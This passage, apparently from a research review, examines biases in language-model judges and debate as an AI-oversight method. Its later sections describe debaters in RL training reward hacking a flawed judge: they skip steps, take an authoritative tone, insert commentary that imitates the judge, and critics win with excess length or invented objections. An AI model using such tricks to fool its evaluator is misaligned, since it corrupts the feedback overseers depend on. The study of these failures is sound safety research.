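Self-correction did better than discussion in every row, though Llama's differences weren't significant, and discussion used two to three and a half times as many tokens. Discussion does look very effective for Qwen in mathematics when compared with a single attempt.

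One of the three ways discussion fails, according to Bertalanič and Fortuna, is "sycophantic conformity", in which agents adopt the majority's answer. The reported rates reach 85.5%, for Qwen on exam questions, but the measure seems to count every agent whose answer matches the previous majority, including agents that already held that answer. On average, 87.2% of the Qwen agents agreed before they had read anything from each other. Better evidence of conformity is that agreement ended higher after discussion (90.1%) than after self-correction (81.7%).

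In "contextual fragility", the extra text disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers in mathematics after reading their peers' responses. Deference probably doesn't fully explain this, because unrelated reasoning also left Ministral far less accurate than self-correction did. Qwen's agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in mathematics after discussion, 6.2% after self-correction and 7.1% after unrelated reasoning, so their peers made almost no difference.

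"Consensus collapse" occurs when at least one agent gives the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. After Ministral agents discussed mathematics problems, at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of them, but the team chose it on only 20.7%. On exam questions, however, this gap was wider after self-correction than after discussion for all three models, so discussion doesn't necessarily cause it. Discussion did reduce the share of questions on which any agent still had the right answer. For Qwen, this share was 74.3% after discussion and 87.7% after self-correction, although when ten agents disagree about a four-option question, at least one will often pick the right option by chance.

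The evidence against discussion is strongest for small models without extended reasoning. With more random sampling, Qwen's self-correction no longer scored higher than discussion on exam questions. In a small test with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, discussion reached 90% on exam questions and self-correction 87%. A larger non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-32B, still did worse with discussion in mathematics, at 58.6% against 63.0%.

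### Yielding and clinging on one scale

An agent can also err by clinging to its own answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, put both errors on one scale. They considered only cases in which an agent and its peer had given different answers, and measured what the agent did next:

conformity = P(agent adopts the peer's answer | they disagreed)

obstinacy = P(agent keeps its own answer | they disagreed)

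The two can add up to less than 1, because the agent may switch to a third answer. The difference between them, Δ, is positive if the agent yields more often than it holds out. But a positive Δ may be reasonable if the agent already had doubts about its answer. Choi and colleagues therefore split Δ into belief and identity:

Δ = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)]/*T*.

Here *a*ₚ and *a*ₒ are the agent's prior support for the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ are the weights it adds because of who gave each answer, and *T* is its total support for all answers after the update. To isolate the effect of identity, the researchers ran the same step with the answers unlabelled, so the agent wasn't told which was its own. The identity bias coefficient is the labelled Δ minus the unlabelled one. It is positive when the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer and negative when they shift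 it towards its own.

The peers were copies of the same model, so neither answer was more reliable on average and an unbiased agent had no reason to lean either way. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the coefficient was positive. Four of the results were:

| Model and task | Conformity | Obstinacy | Δ with labels | Δ without labels | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
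| GPT-OSS-20B, sentence completion | 0.588 | 0.408 | 0.180 | −0.069 | 0.249 |
| Mistral-7B, graduate-level science | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.005 | −0.082 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 0.233 | 0.535 | −0.302 | −0.157 | −0.145 |

On the science questions, Mistral appeared perfectly balanced with the labels but leaned slightly towards its own answer without them, a lean the labels had offset. In mathematics it stuck to its own answers, and the labels accounted for about half of this tendency.

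Position bias may explain part of these coefficients. The labelled prompt always put the agent's own answer first and its peer's second, while the unlabelled prompt put them in random order. A model that favours the last text it reads would therefore seem to defer to its peer under the labelled prompt, but this preference would average out under the unlabelled one. A labelled prompt with the answers in random order would separate position bias from the effect of the labels.

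The results also seem to conflict with those of Chae and colleagues, whose judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. This may be because Chae and colleagues asked for a rating, while Choi and colleagues asked the agent to consider other opinions and provide an updated response, which hints that its first answer needs changing. Asking a model "Are you sure?" just after it has answered may have a similar effect.

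### From discussion to judged debate

Debaters with assigned sides come closest to yielding when they make concessions, which experimenters can count. Yielding matters more when a debater is allowed to agree with the other side, as Elasky and colleagues' critics were. A critic that defers to a wrong solution leaves the judge without the objection it needs. The results on conformity may also apply to panels of judges that confer before voting.

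The poor accuracy of discussion among copies of one model doesn't apply to oversight experiments. The copies have roughly the same information, so they gain little from discussion, whereas debaters usually have more information than the judge. Voting failures don't apply either, since the debaters don't vote on the verdict.

The effect of labels plausibly carries over to debate judges. A judge that gives a provisional answer, reads a debate and then sees its earlier answer again is much like Choi and colleagues' agents. It might abandon a right answer because the prompt invites it to update, even if neither debater has given it a reason to.

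The controls in *The Cost of Consensus* would also be useful in studies of judged debates, because a judge that reads a debate gets more text and another chance to think, as well as the arguments. Experimenters could have one judge reconsider the question alone and another read a debate about an unrelated question, then compare both with a judge that reads the real debate.

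## Human and model judges compared

Replacing a model judge with a person won't remove a bias that people share. Psychologists described human counterparts of all three biases decades ago, but people and models can reach the same biased verdict for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one may fail on the other.

### Overclaiming and own text

In 1979, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how much each contributed to shared activities such as housework. A couple's two shares usually added up to more than 100%. People also took too much of the blame for things like causing arguments, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly's main explanation was that people recall their own contributions more easily than a partner's.

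Panickssery and colleagues used the same arithmetic when they added up how often two models each preferred their own summary. The memory explanation doesn't apply to a model that judges in a fresh conversation, because it has no record of having written either text. It may still favour its own because of the style, the predictable wording or a mistake that it makes both as writer and as judge. The couples were also estimating who had done more, while the models were judging which summary was better.

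The behavior in the label experiments is closer to human pride, because the judges in Chae and colleagues' study gave a selection a higher score when the prompt said it was their own, even if it wasn't.

A person who judges a debate between two models wrote neither speech, so they can't show a preference for their own text. It is therefore fair to call this bias "specific to language models" in debate, though people may well be lenient when they grade their own work.

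### First and last impressions

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 explains why people sometimes favour the first evidence they read and sometimes the last. Let *S* be a person's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and let *e* be the strength of a new piece of evidence. In a simplified form, the person updates like this:

supporting evidence: new *S* = *S* + *e*(1 − *S*)

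opposing evidence: new *S* = *S* − *eS*

Opposing evidence lowers belief more when belief is high. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and reads one piece of evidence on each side, both with *e* = 0.5. If the supporting piece comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the opposing piece comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both cases the final belief leans toward the piece read last, which is a recency effect.

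Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency whenever people update their beliefs after each piece of evidence. People who give a single verdict at the end may instead anchor on the first piece and treat the rest as a correction, which produces primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted this for a short series of simple evidence. They expected complex evidence to make people update as they read, which produces recency again. In a long series, they expected people to pay less attention to the later pieces.

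Position bias in general is therefore not specific to language models. Khan and colleagues also found some in their human debate judges, although they report its size inconsistently. But the human theory doesn't cover answer labels, so it doesn't account for Llama 2 still choosing "(B)" when the experimenters moved it to the top of the list. It also doesn't predict a preference for the second text as strong as the one Zhang and colleagues measured in Claude Haiku 4.5.

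### The Brown University experiment

The most detailed recent evidence on human debate judges comes from a detective-story experiment that Liu and colleagues ran at Brown University, using four mysteries. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had suspected that person most. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the story, then said who was guilty and earned a bonus if they were right.

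For each of four stories, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. Each manipulated debate applied one of four rhetorical techniques to one of the two sides, and the researchers wrote two versions of each combination. The manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal changed, but its opening speech and all the other side's speeches stayed the same.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
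|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in its opening speech | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Built its case on a fallacy, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, but together they shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (p = 0.002). This is half the difference between the first speaker's estimated win rate when its own speeches are manipulated (69.3%) and when its opponent's are (52.0%). In the log-odds formula for biased judges, the shift corresponds to a pull *b* of about 0.37.

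In the raw counts, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in ordinary debates, 66.9% when its own speeches were manipulated and 49.7% when the second speaker's were. So the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. The ordinary debates had only 72 judges, so the comparison with them is imprecise.

Part of the shift may also have been reasonable, because the verbose debater gave an extra reason as well as extra words.

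Liu and colleagues also had six models judge each manipulated debate, and regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques that had already worked on a model, not of rhetoric in general. This makes the experiment a fair test of a debater that practises on model judges and is then judged by a person.

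### Did the first speaker have an advantage?

People were right in 63% of debates when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 41% when the accuser spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, at 75% and 32%. Speaking order was confounded with story, although Liu and colleagues say that their design avoided confounding by balancing the order. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so any difference between the two pairs of stories would look like an effect of order.

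The stories did differ. Among people who explained their verdicts in writing, accuracy was:

| Story | Culprit's accuser | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Spoke first | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Spoke first | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Spoke second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Spoke second | 29% |

If order made no difference, the two stories with the culprit's accuser first would still rank as the top two one time in six. Having 369 participants doesn't help much, because there are only four stories.

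If the first pair of stories simply had stronger arguments for the truth, the six models should also have judged that pair more accurately. In the four ordinary debates, however, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on that pair and 8 of 12 on the other. This slightly favours a real order effect in people, though 24 verdicts are very few, and people and models may find different stories easy. Swapping the speaking order within each story would settle the question. A first-speaker advantage would also be at odds with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts a recency effect, where later arguments have more influence, for a short series of complex arguments.

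The participants learned little about who was guilty. In ordinary debates, they sided with the first speaker 75% of the time when that speaker was right and 68% of the time when that speaker was wrong. Across all the debates, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### People and models on the same debates

Liu and colleagues had planned to compare people with the model judges but dropped the analysis. In the published data, 97 of the models' 384 verdicts (25%) moved with the manipulation. This rate can't be compared with the human one, because the researchers had kept only debates in which a model's verdict had moved. A comparison of people with models can also depend heavily on the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 4 of the 64 manipulated debates, GPT-5.4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24.

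After giving their verdicts, the human judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. About 55% reported it in manipulated debates and 49% in ordinary ones, so their impressions depended little on whether a debate was manipulated. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the others (48% versus 63%). Noticing the technique may have made them less likely to choose that side, or people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

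People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and those most familiar with detective stories did worse than those least familiar (42% versus 58%).

Judges who relied on physical evidence seemed to do much better, answering correctly 77% of the time against 46% for the others. But the difference again varied by story. In the necklace mystery, those judges were right 85% of the time and the others 25%, while in the quarterback mystery they did slightly worse than the others.

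### Beliefs the judge brings

The human counterpart of favouring one's own answer is confirmation bias. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing and became more extreme after reading both.

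Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate overcomes judges' existing beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

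Debate raised sceptics' accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, as large a gain as the other judges made. But the two groups had started only two points apart, so a general distrust of masks or vaccines evidently had little effect on whether someone judged a specific claim correctly. This makes the experiment a weak test of debate against false beliefs. Judges' confidence in their first answer is better evidence of how debate affects such beliefs. Judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence corrected it in a third of debates, while those below 40% confidence did so in 62%.

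Carro and colleagues tied general beliefs to specific answers more closely. They wrote pairs of statements on ten scientific topics, including supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. For instance, someone who wrongly thinks that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft will probably also reject the statement that the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short speeches. About half the human judges in each experiment held the false general belief.

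The five human experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 other people, accuracy was 51.3% before consultancy and 48.8% after, while confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Judges' accuracy improved convincingly after debate, but their final accuracy of 57.6% is within the range that 92 judges could produce by guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it would have gained almost nine points if the debate had merely led everyone to guess. The final gap between the groups, also about nine points, could easily be due to chance.

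### Unequal starting points

The title of the paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests a sharp contrast. When the models judged without any prompted belief, the results varied:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
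| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |

Three small open models did worse after debate, though the fall was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which went from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The larger models started so high that they had few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. Measured in log-odds, GPT-5.2's gain of 0.52 is not far below the human gain of 0.66. The effect of the starting point is clearest when one counts the judges' changes of mind:

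| | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 38 of 92 | 162 of 190 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Right after the debate | 53 of 92 | 150 of 190 |

Much of the contrast between the human gain in accuracy and Sonnet's loss comes from their different starting accuracies. People and Sonnet abandoned right answers at the same rate, though people were better at correcting wrong ones. If people had started at Sonnet's 85.3% and kept their own rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. With the human starting accuracy and its own rates, Sonnet would have risen to about 47%. These estimates are rough, because the 15% of questions that Sonnet initially got wrong are probably the harder ones.

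### Prompted beliefs and real ones

To bring the starting points closer together, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. GPT-4o's overall accuracy then rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Both gains were significant, so "weaker AI models do not" is too broad. The other three showed almost no change overall, but the two halves of each group of judges often behaved differently:

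| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

(The whole-number percentages follow from each model's overall accuracy and its accuracy with the false belief.)

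The effect of prior belief on people fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 in log-odds, while its much stronger effect on Sonnet grew slightly. People with the false belief improved by a large margin, though their accuracy still ended below 50%. Their gain was 11 more right answers among 45 people, too few to be statistically significant on its own.

A prompted belief is also a poor substitute for a real one. The human judges' confidence averaged only 58 out of 100 before the debate. The models were instructed to act as if they held a belief, usually one that contradicted what they had learned in training, so a model that keeps a false answer may only be following its prompt. Prompt-following doesn't fully explain the results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected false answers more often than Gemini 3 Flash did under the same instructions.

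When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs and asked it to imitate them, it judged 77% to 79% of debates correctly, compared with 70% for the participants themselves. Without these personas, it was right 69.8% of the time and agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of debates. Two judges with that accuracy would agree on about 58% of debates if their mistakes were unrelated. With personas, agreement was 66.1%, so the imitation didn't reproduce the mistakes that individual people made.

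People and language models both favour their own answers. In these experiments, models prompted to hold a false belief were usually harder to correct than people who held one weakly, but nobody has compared the models with people who are equally certain.

### Giving way to a single adviser

Debate researchers worry about sycophancy in models, but people also defer to models. Consultancies with a consultant who contradicts the judge resemble the rebuttal experiments on models. The following table sets Rahman and colleagues' human judges beside the eight models that Kim and Khashabi confronted with another model's full reasoning:

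| Judge | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, opposed by a consultant | 51% | 75% |
| Models, replying to a user's rebuttal | 45% | 66% |

People judged true-or-false claims over three rounds, while the models answered multiple-choice questions and received one reply. Both groups still often gave up their answers when challenged, and did so more often when those answers were wrong. When a consultant argued against a right answer, people with mainstream beliefs gave it up 61% of the time and sceptics 39%, perhaps because sceptics were warier of an apparent expert.

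Deferring to an adviser can be sensible if the adviser is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first experiment, 192 people talked to a version of GPT-4 about specialist questions on which it was 75% accurate. Anyone who always adopted its answer would have scored 75%, which is hard to beat without expertise.

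Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of eight points on those would add just two points to the total, and needless doubt about its right answers would reduce that gain. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

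Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The people working with the chatbot may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to it on the rest, without any skill at cross-examination. They may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest.

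### Conformity in panels

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the actors, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. Conformity fell sharply when one actor gave the right answer or when participants wrote their answers privately.

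Panels of model judges show a similar pattern. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted some to hold the true belief and the rest the false one, and let them discuss the debate for three rounds. In three-judge panels, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. The drop came mainly from panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

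The minority didn't give way only when it was wrong:

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who switched | Minority judges with the false belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Sonnet | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Sonnet | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may be more persuasive among copies of one model. Another explanation they offer is that judges commit more firmly to a false belief when a prompt gives them one. In the three-judge panels, the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for confidence. The judges in the mixed panels came from five models, but each was also given a demographic persona, so the choice of models may not be what reversed the pattern.

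Among the copies of Sonnet, minority judges switched less often in panels of seven, where a minority can have up to three members, than in panels of three, where it has only one. Similarly, participants in Asch's experiments conformed less when they had an ally.

Human panels gained little from discussing the debate. In small chat groups, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining separate votes looked better. When the researchers put people who had seen the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

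Human and model conformity differ in the role that social pressure plays. Asch's participants had to disagree with a group in person, and many more resisted the majority when nobody would hear their answer. A model has no social standing to lose, and Shapira and colleagues' test with a private grader suggests that it will agree even without an audience.

Sycophancy is therefore only partly specific to language models, since people also commonly give way to a reasoned objection or a majority. The large effects of small changes in wording, such as the change from Kim and Khashabi's blunt replies to their formal ones, are more likely to be peculiar to models, but this will remain uncertain until someone tests people with the same replies.

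## Training runs: what debaters learn from a flawed judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have used debaters not trained to debate. Training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what its judge rewards.

### From verdict to reward

Anthropic's 2023 experiment shows the basic method. A model fine-tuned from Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers to a question about a hidden story. The judge read both, and the researchers took its logits for the tokens "A" and "B". (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The argument for A earned

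logit(A) − logit(B),

and the argument for B earned the same number with the opposite sign. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring arguments more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

This difference is the log-odds of A against B, so a constant leaning in the judge enters the reward as the *b* of the earlier formula. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. With made-up merits, the rewards would be:

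| Argument | Its answer comes first | Its answer comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument for the right answer | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weak argument for the right answer | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best argument for the wrong answer | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The strong argument earns 0.6 more than the weak one in either position, so a debater with an assigned answer still learns to write the strong argument, and the judge's position bias only adds noise. But if the debater can choose its answer and knows that the wrong one will come first, it earns 0.6 by defending the wrong answer and at most −0.2 by defending the right one. Randomising the order after the debater has chosen restores the incentive to be honest, because the wrong answer then earns −0.4 on average and the right one 0.8.

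Randomising the order of the arguments works less well if the reward is a probability. When the judge has no leaning, the strong argument raises the probability of winning by 14 points over the weak one. With a leaning of 3, the gain averaged over both orders is 3 points, because the judge's probability is close to 0 or 1 in either order. This gives the debater a much weaker incentive to improve.

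Assigning sides at random also can't remove a bias that depends on the text. If a judge prefers its own style, a speech with slightly more of that style than the opposing speech gets a higher reward. Training therefore pushes both debaters towards that style, even in self-play, where the preference would otherwise cancel out.

Before Anthropic began training the judge, the debater similarly learned a stock opening for arguments for wrong answers, because the judge favoured it. Training the judge alongside the debater, on questions with known answers, fixed this. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from better use of the arguments and not from learning to guess.

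The judge did not become clearly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. Training it also required an answer key, which doesn't exist for the questions debate is meant for. The researchers planned to train a judge on tasks with known answers and then use it on new tasks without further training.

### Self-play with a less agreeable judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of question in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo.

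Arnesen and colleagues first had to correct the judge. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time. They called this sycophancy and fine-tuned the judge on verdicts people had given in earlier debates and consultancies. The fine-tuned judge agreed with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time.

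Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches, shown to the judge in random order. To create training data, the researchers had one debater write two versions of each speech and continued the debate from both. This gave four finished debates, and the score *C* of a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side across the debates that contained it. For two versions with scores *C*₀ and *C*₁, the training target was

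P(first version is better) = σ(7(*C*₀ − *C*₁)).

A score of 0.8 against 0.7 gives a target of 67%. Subtracting the scores cancels any fixed amount that the judge adds to both, though a strong leaning still shrinks the difference between them, as in the earlier example. The team also tried log-odds as the reward, but the debater trained that way won only 42% of its debates against the one trained on confidence.

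Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although neither the judge nor the debater received the right answers during this stage. Training consultants to win had no clear effect on accuracy.

To find out what the opponent contributed, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

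| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Averaging the two separate verdicts cancels any constant tendency to agree with the speaker. Some of the 4-point gain could come from that, but the fine-tuning had already reduced the tendency, so the extra evidence probably mattered more. Rebuttals seem to have added little, since one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were just as accurate as two-round ones.

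The trained debater used 96% more quoted words than before training. The trained consultant used fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The correlation between win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against. The high correlation for debaters is weaker evidence that they had not done the same, because both judges are OpenAI models and may share many biases.

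### One speaker, a critic and a rebuttal

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of which problems a debate opponent prevents. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward. Reward hacking is learning to earn that reward without doing the task well.

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The team compared three formats:

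- **One speaker.** A proposer solves the problem and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Two speakers.** A critic reads the solution and responds before the judge decides.
- **Rebuttal.** The proposer also answers the critic, so it has the last word.

The same model played proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each transcript, and each one's reward was its share of the votes. A separate run rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, to show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

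Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* be the right solutions that the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. For example, if a proposer solves 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 12 of the wrong ones, the proposer's win rate, which is its reward, is 75% and the MCC is 0.53. If the proposer then learns to be more convincing but no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The win rate would rise to 96% and the MCC would fall to 0.20.

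With one speaker, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined. The proposer skipped steps, adopted an authoritative tone and added commentary that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitation. The judge's written assessments also became shorter and more superficial.

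With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Holding accuracy near its peak matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

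The critic limits exploitation because it gains whatever the proposer loses. If the proposer finds a trick that gets wrong solutions accepted, the critic can raise its own reward by exposing those solutions. But the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic worked no better than no critic.

Part of the benefit may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so at any given step the proposer had had less opportunity to learn tricks. However, matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and the judge remained reliable after that. A one-speaker run at the lower learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

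### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a limit on the critic's length, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They say the critic had an advantage because it saw the solution first and could adapt its reply, while the proposer had to prepare for any criticism. The main runs limited critics to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have prevented some useful explanations.

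The critic was instructed to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic with an adversarial prompt. Reward can therefore remove a critic's tendency to agree, but in this case the critic learned to object to correct and incorrect solutions alike.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a weaker judge, and the critic did more damage. According to Kenton and colleagues, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on more basic mathematics problems and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the team limited the model's reasoning because it could already solve most of the problems.

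Solutions improved even though the judge got worse, because the proposer needs only a difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions. If the critic defeats 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones, the judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but the proposer still wins four times as often with a correct solution (20% versus 5%).

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their own judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC fell fastest with one speaker. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more, bringing solution accuracy close to that of the two-speaker format with the normal judge. The critic often invented errors, which the weakened judge tended to believe when nobody replied. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

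In another test, the proposer was prompted to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Training overrode this instruction too, apparently because solving the problem was easier than defending a planned mistake. Accuracy recovered to about its usual peak in each format.

The judge's weaknesses also seem to carry over from one problem to another. When the model trained on the answer key, its reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to exploit the same judge errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

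### Exploitation is not a measurement of bias

None of these experiments measured position bias or egocentric bias. Only Arnesen and colleagues reported a figure for what they called sycophancy, and that figure, 72%, could come from one-sided evidence as well as from deference. The other three studies show only that debaters can exploit a judge.

The exploits may still overlap with the three biases. Commentary that imitates an approving judge is much like a stated opinion, so a judge that follows it may be sycophantic. The experimenters could test this by deleting the commentary from finished solutions and having the judge assess them again.

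The benefit of a rebuttal could partly reflect position bias, if the weak judge favoured the last speaker. Adding a rebuttal gave the judge more information, but it also gave the last word to the proposer instead of the critic. A change in the judge's prompt may also have contributed, since only the rebuttal version included an instruction to ignore who spoke last.

In both of the larger studies, the judge may have preferred text from related models. Arnesen and colleagues first trained their debater on speeches mostly by GPT-4-Turbo, which they then used as the judge, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models in every role. As in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, this preference would mainly help a single speaker. Having a model from another family judge saved transcripts from several stages of training would show whether the debaters had learned to write for their own judge.

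## Trials of remedies

Most remedies change what the judge reads or how experimenters combine its verdicts, and a few change the judge itself. Nearly all the trials have used short answers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to debates.

### Judging in both orders

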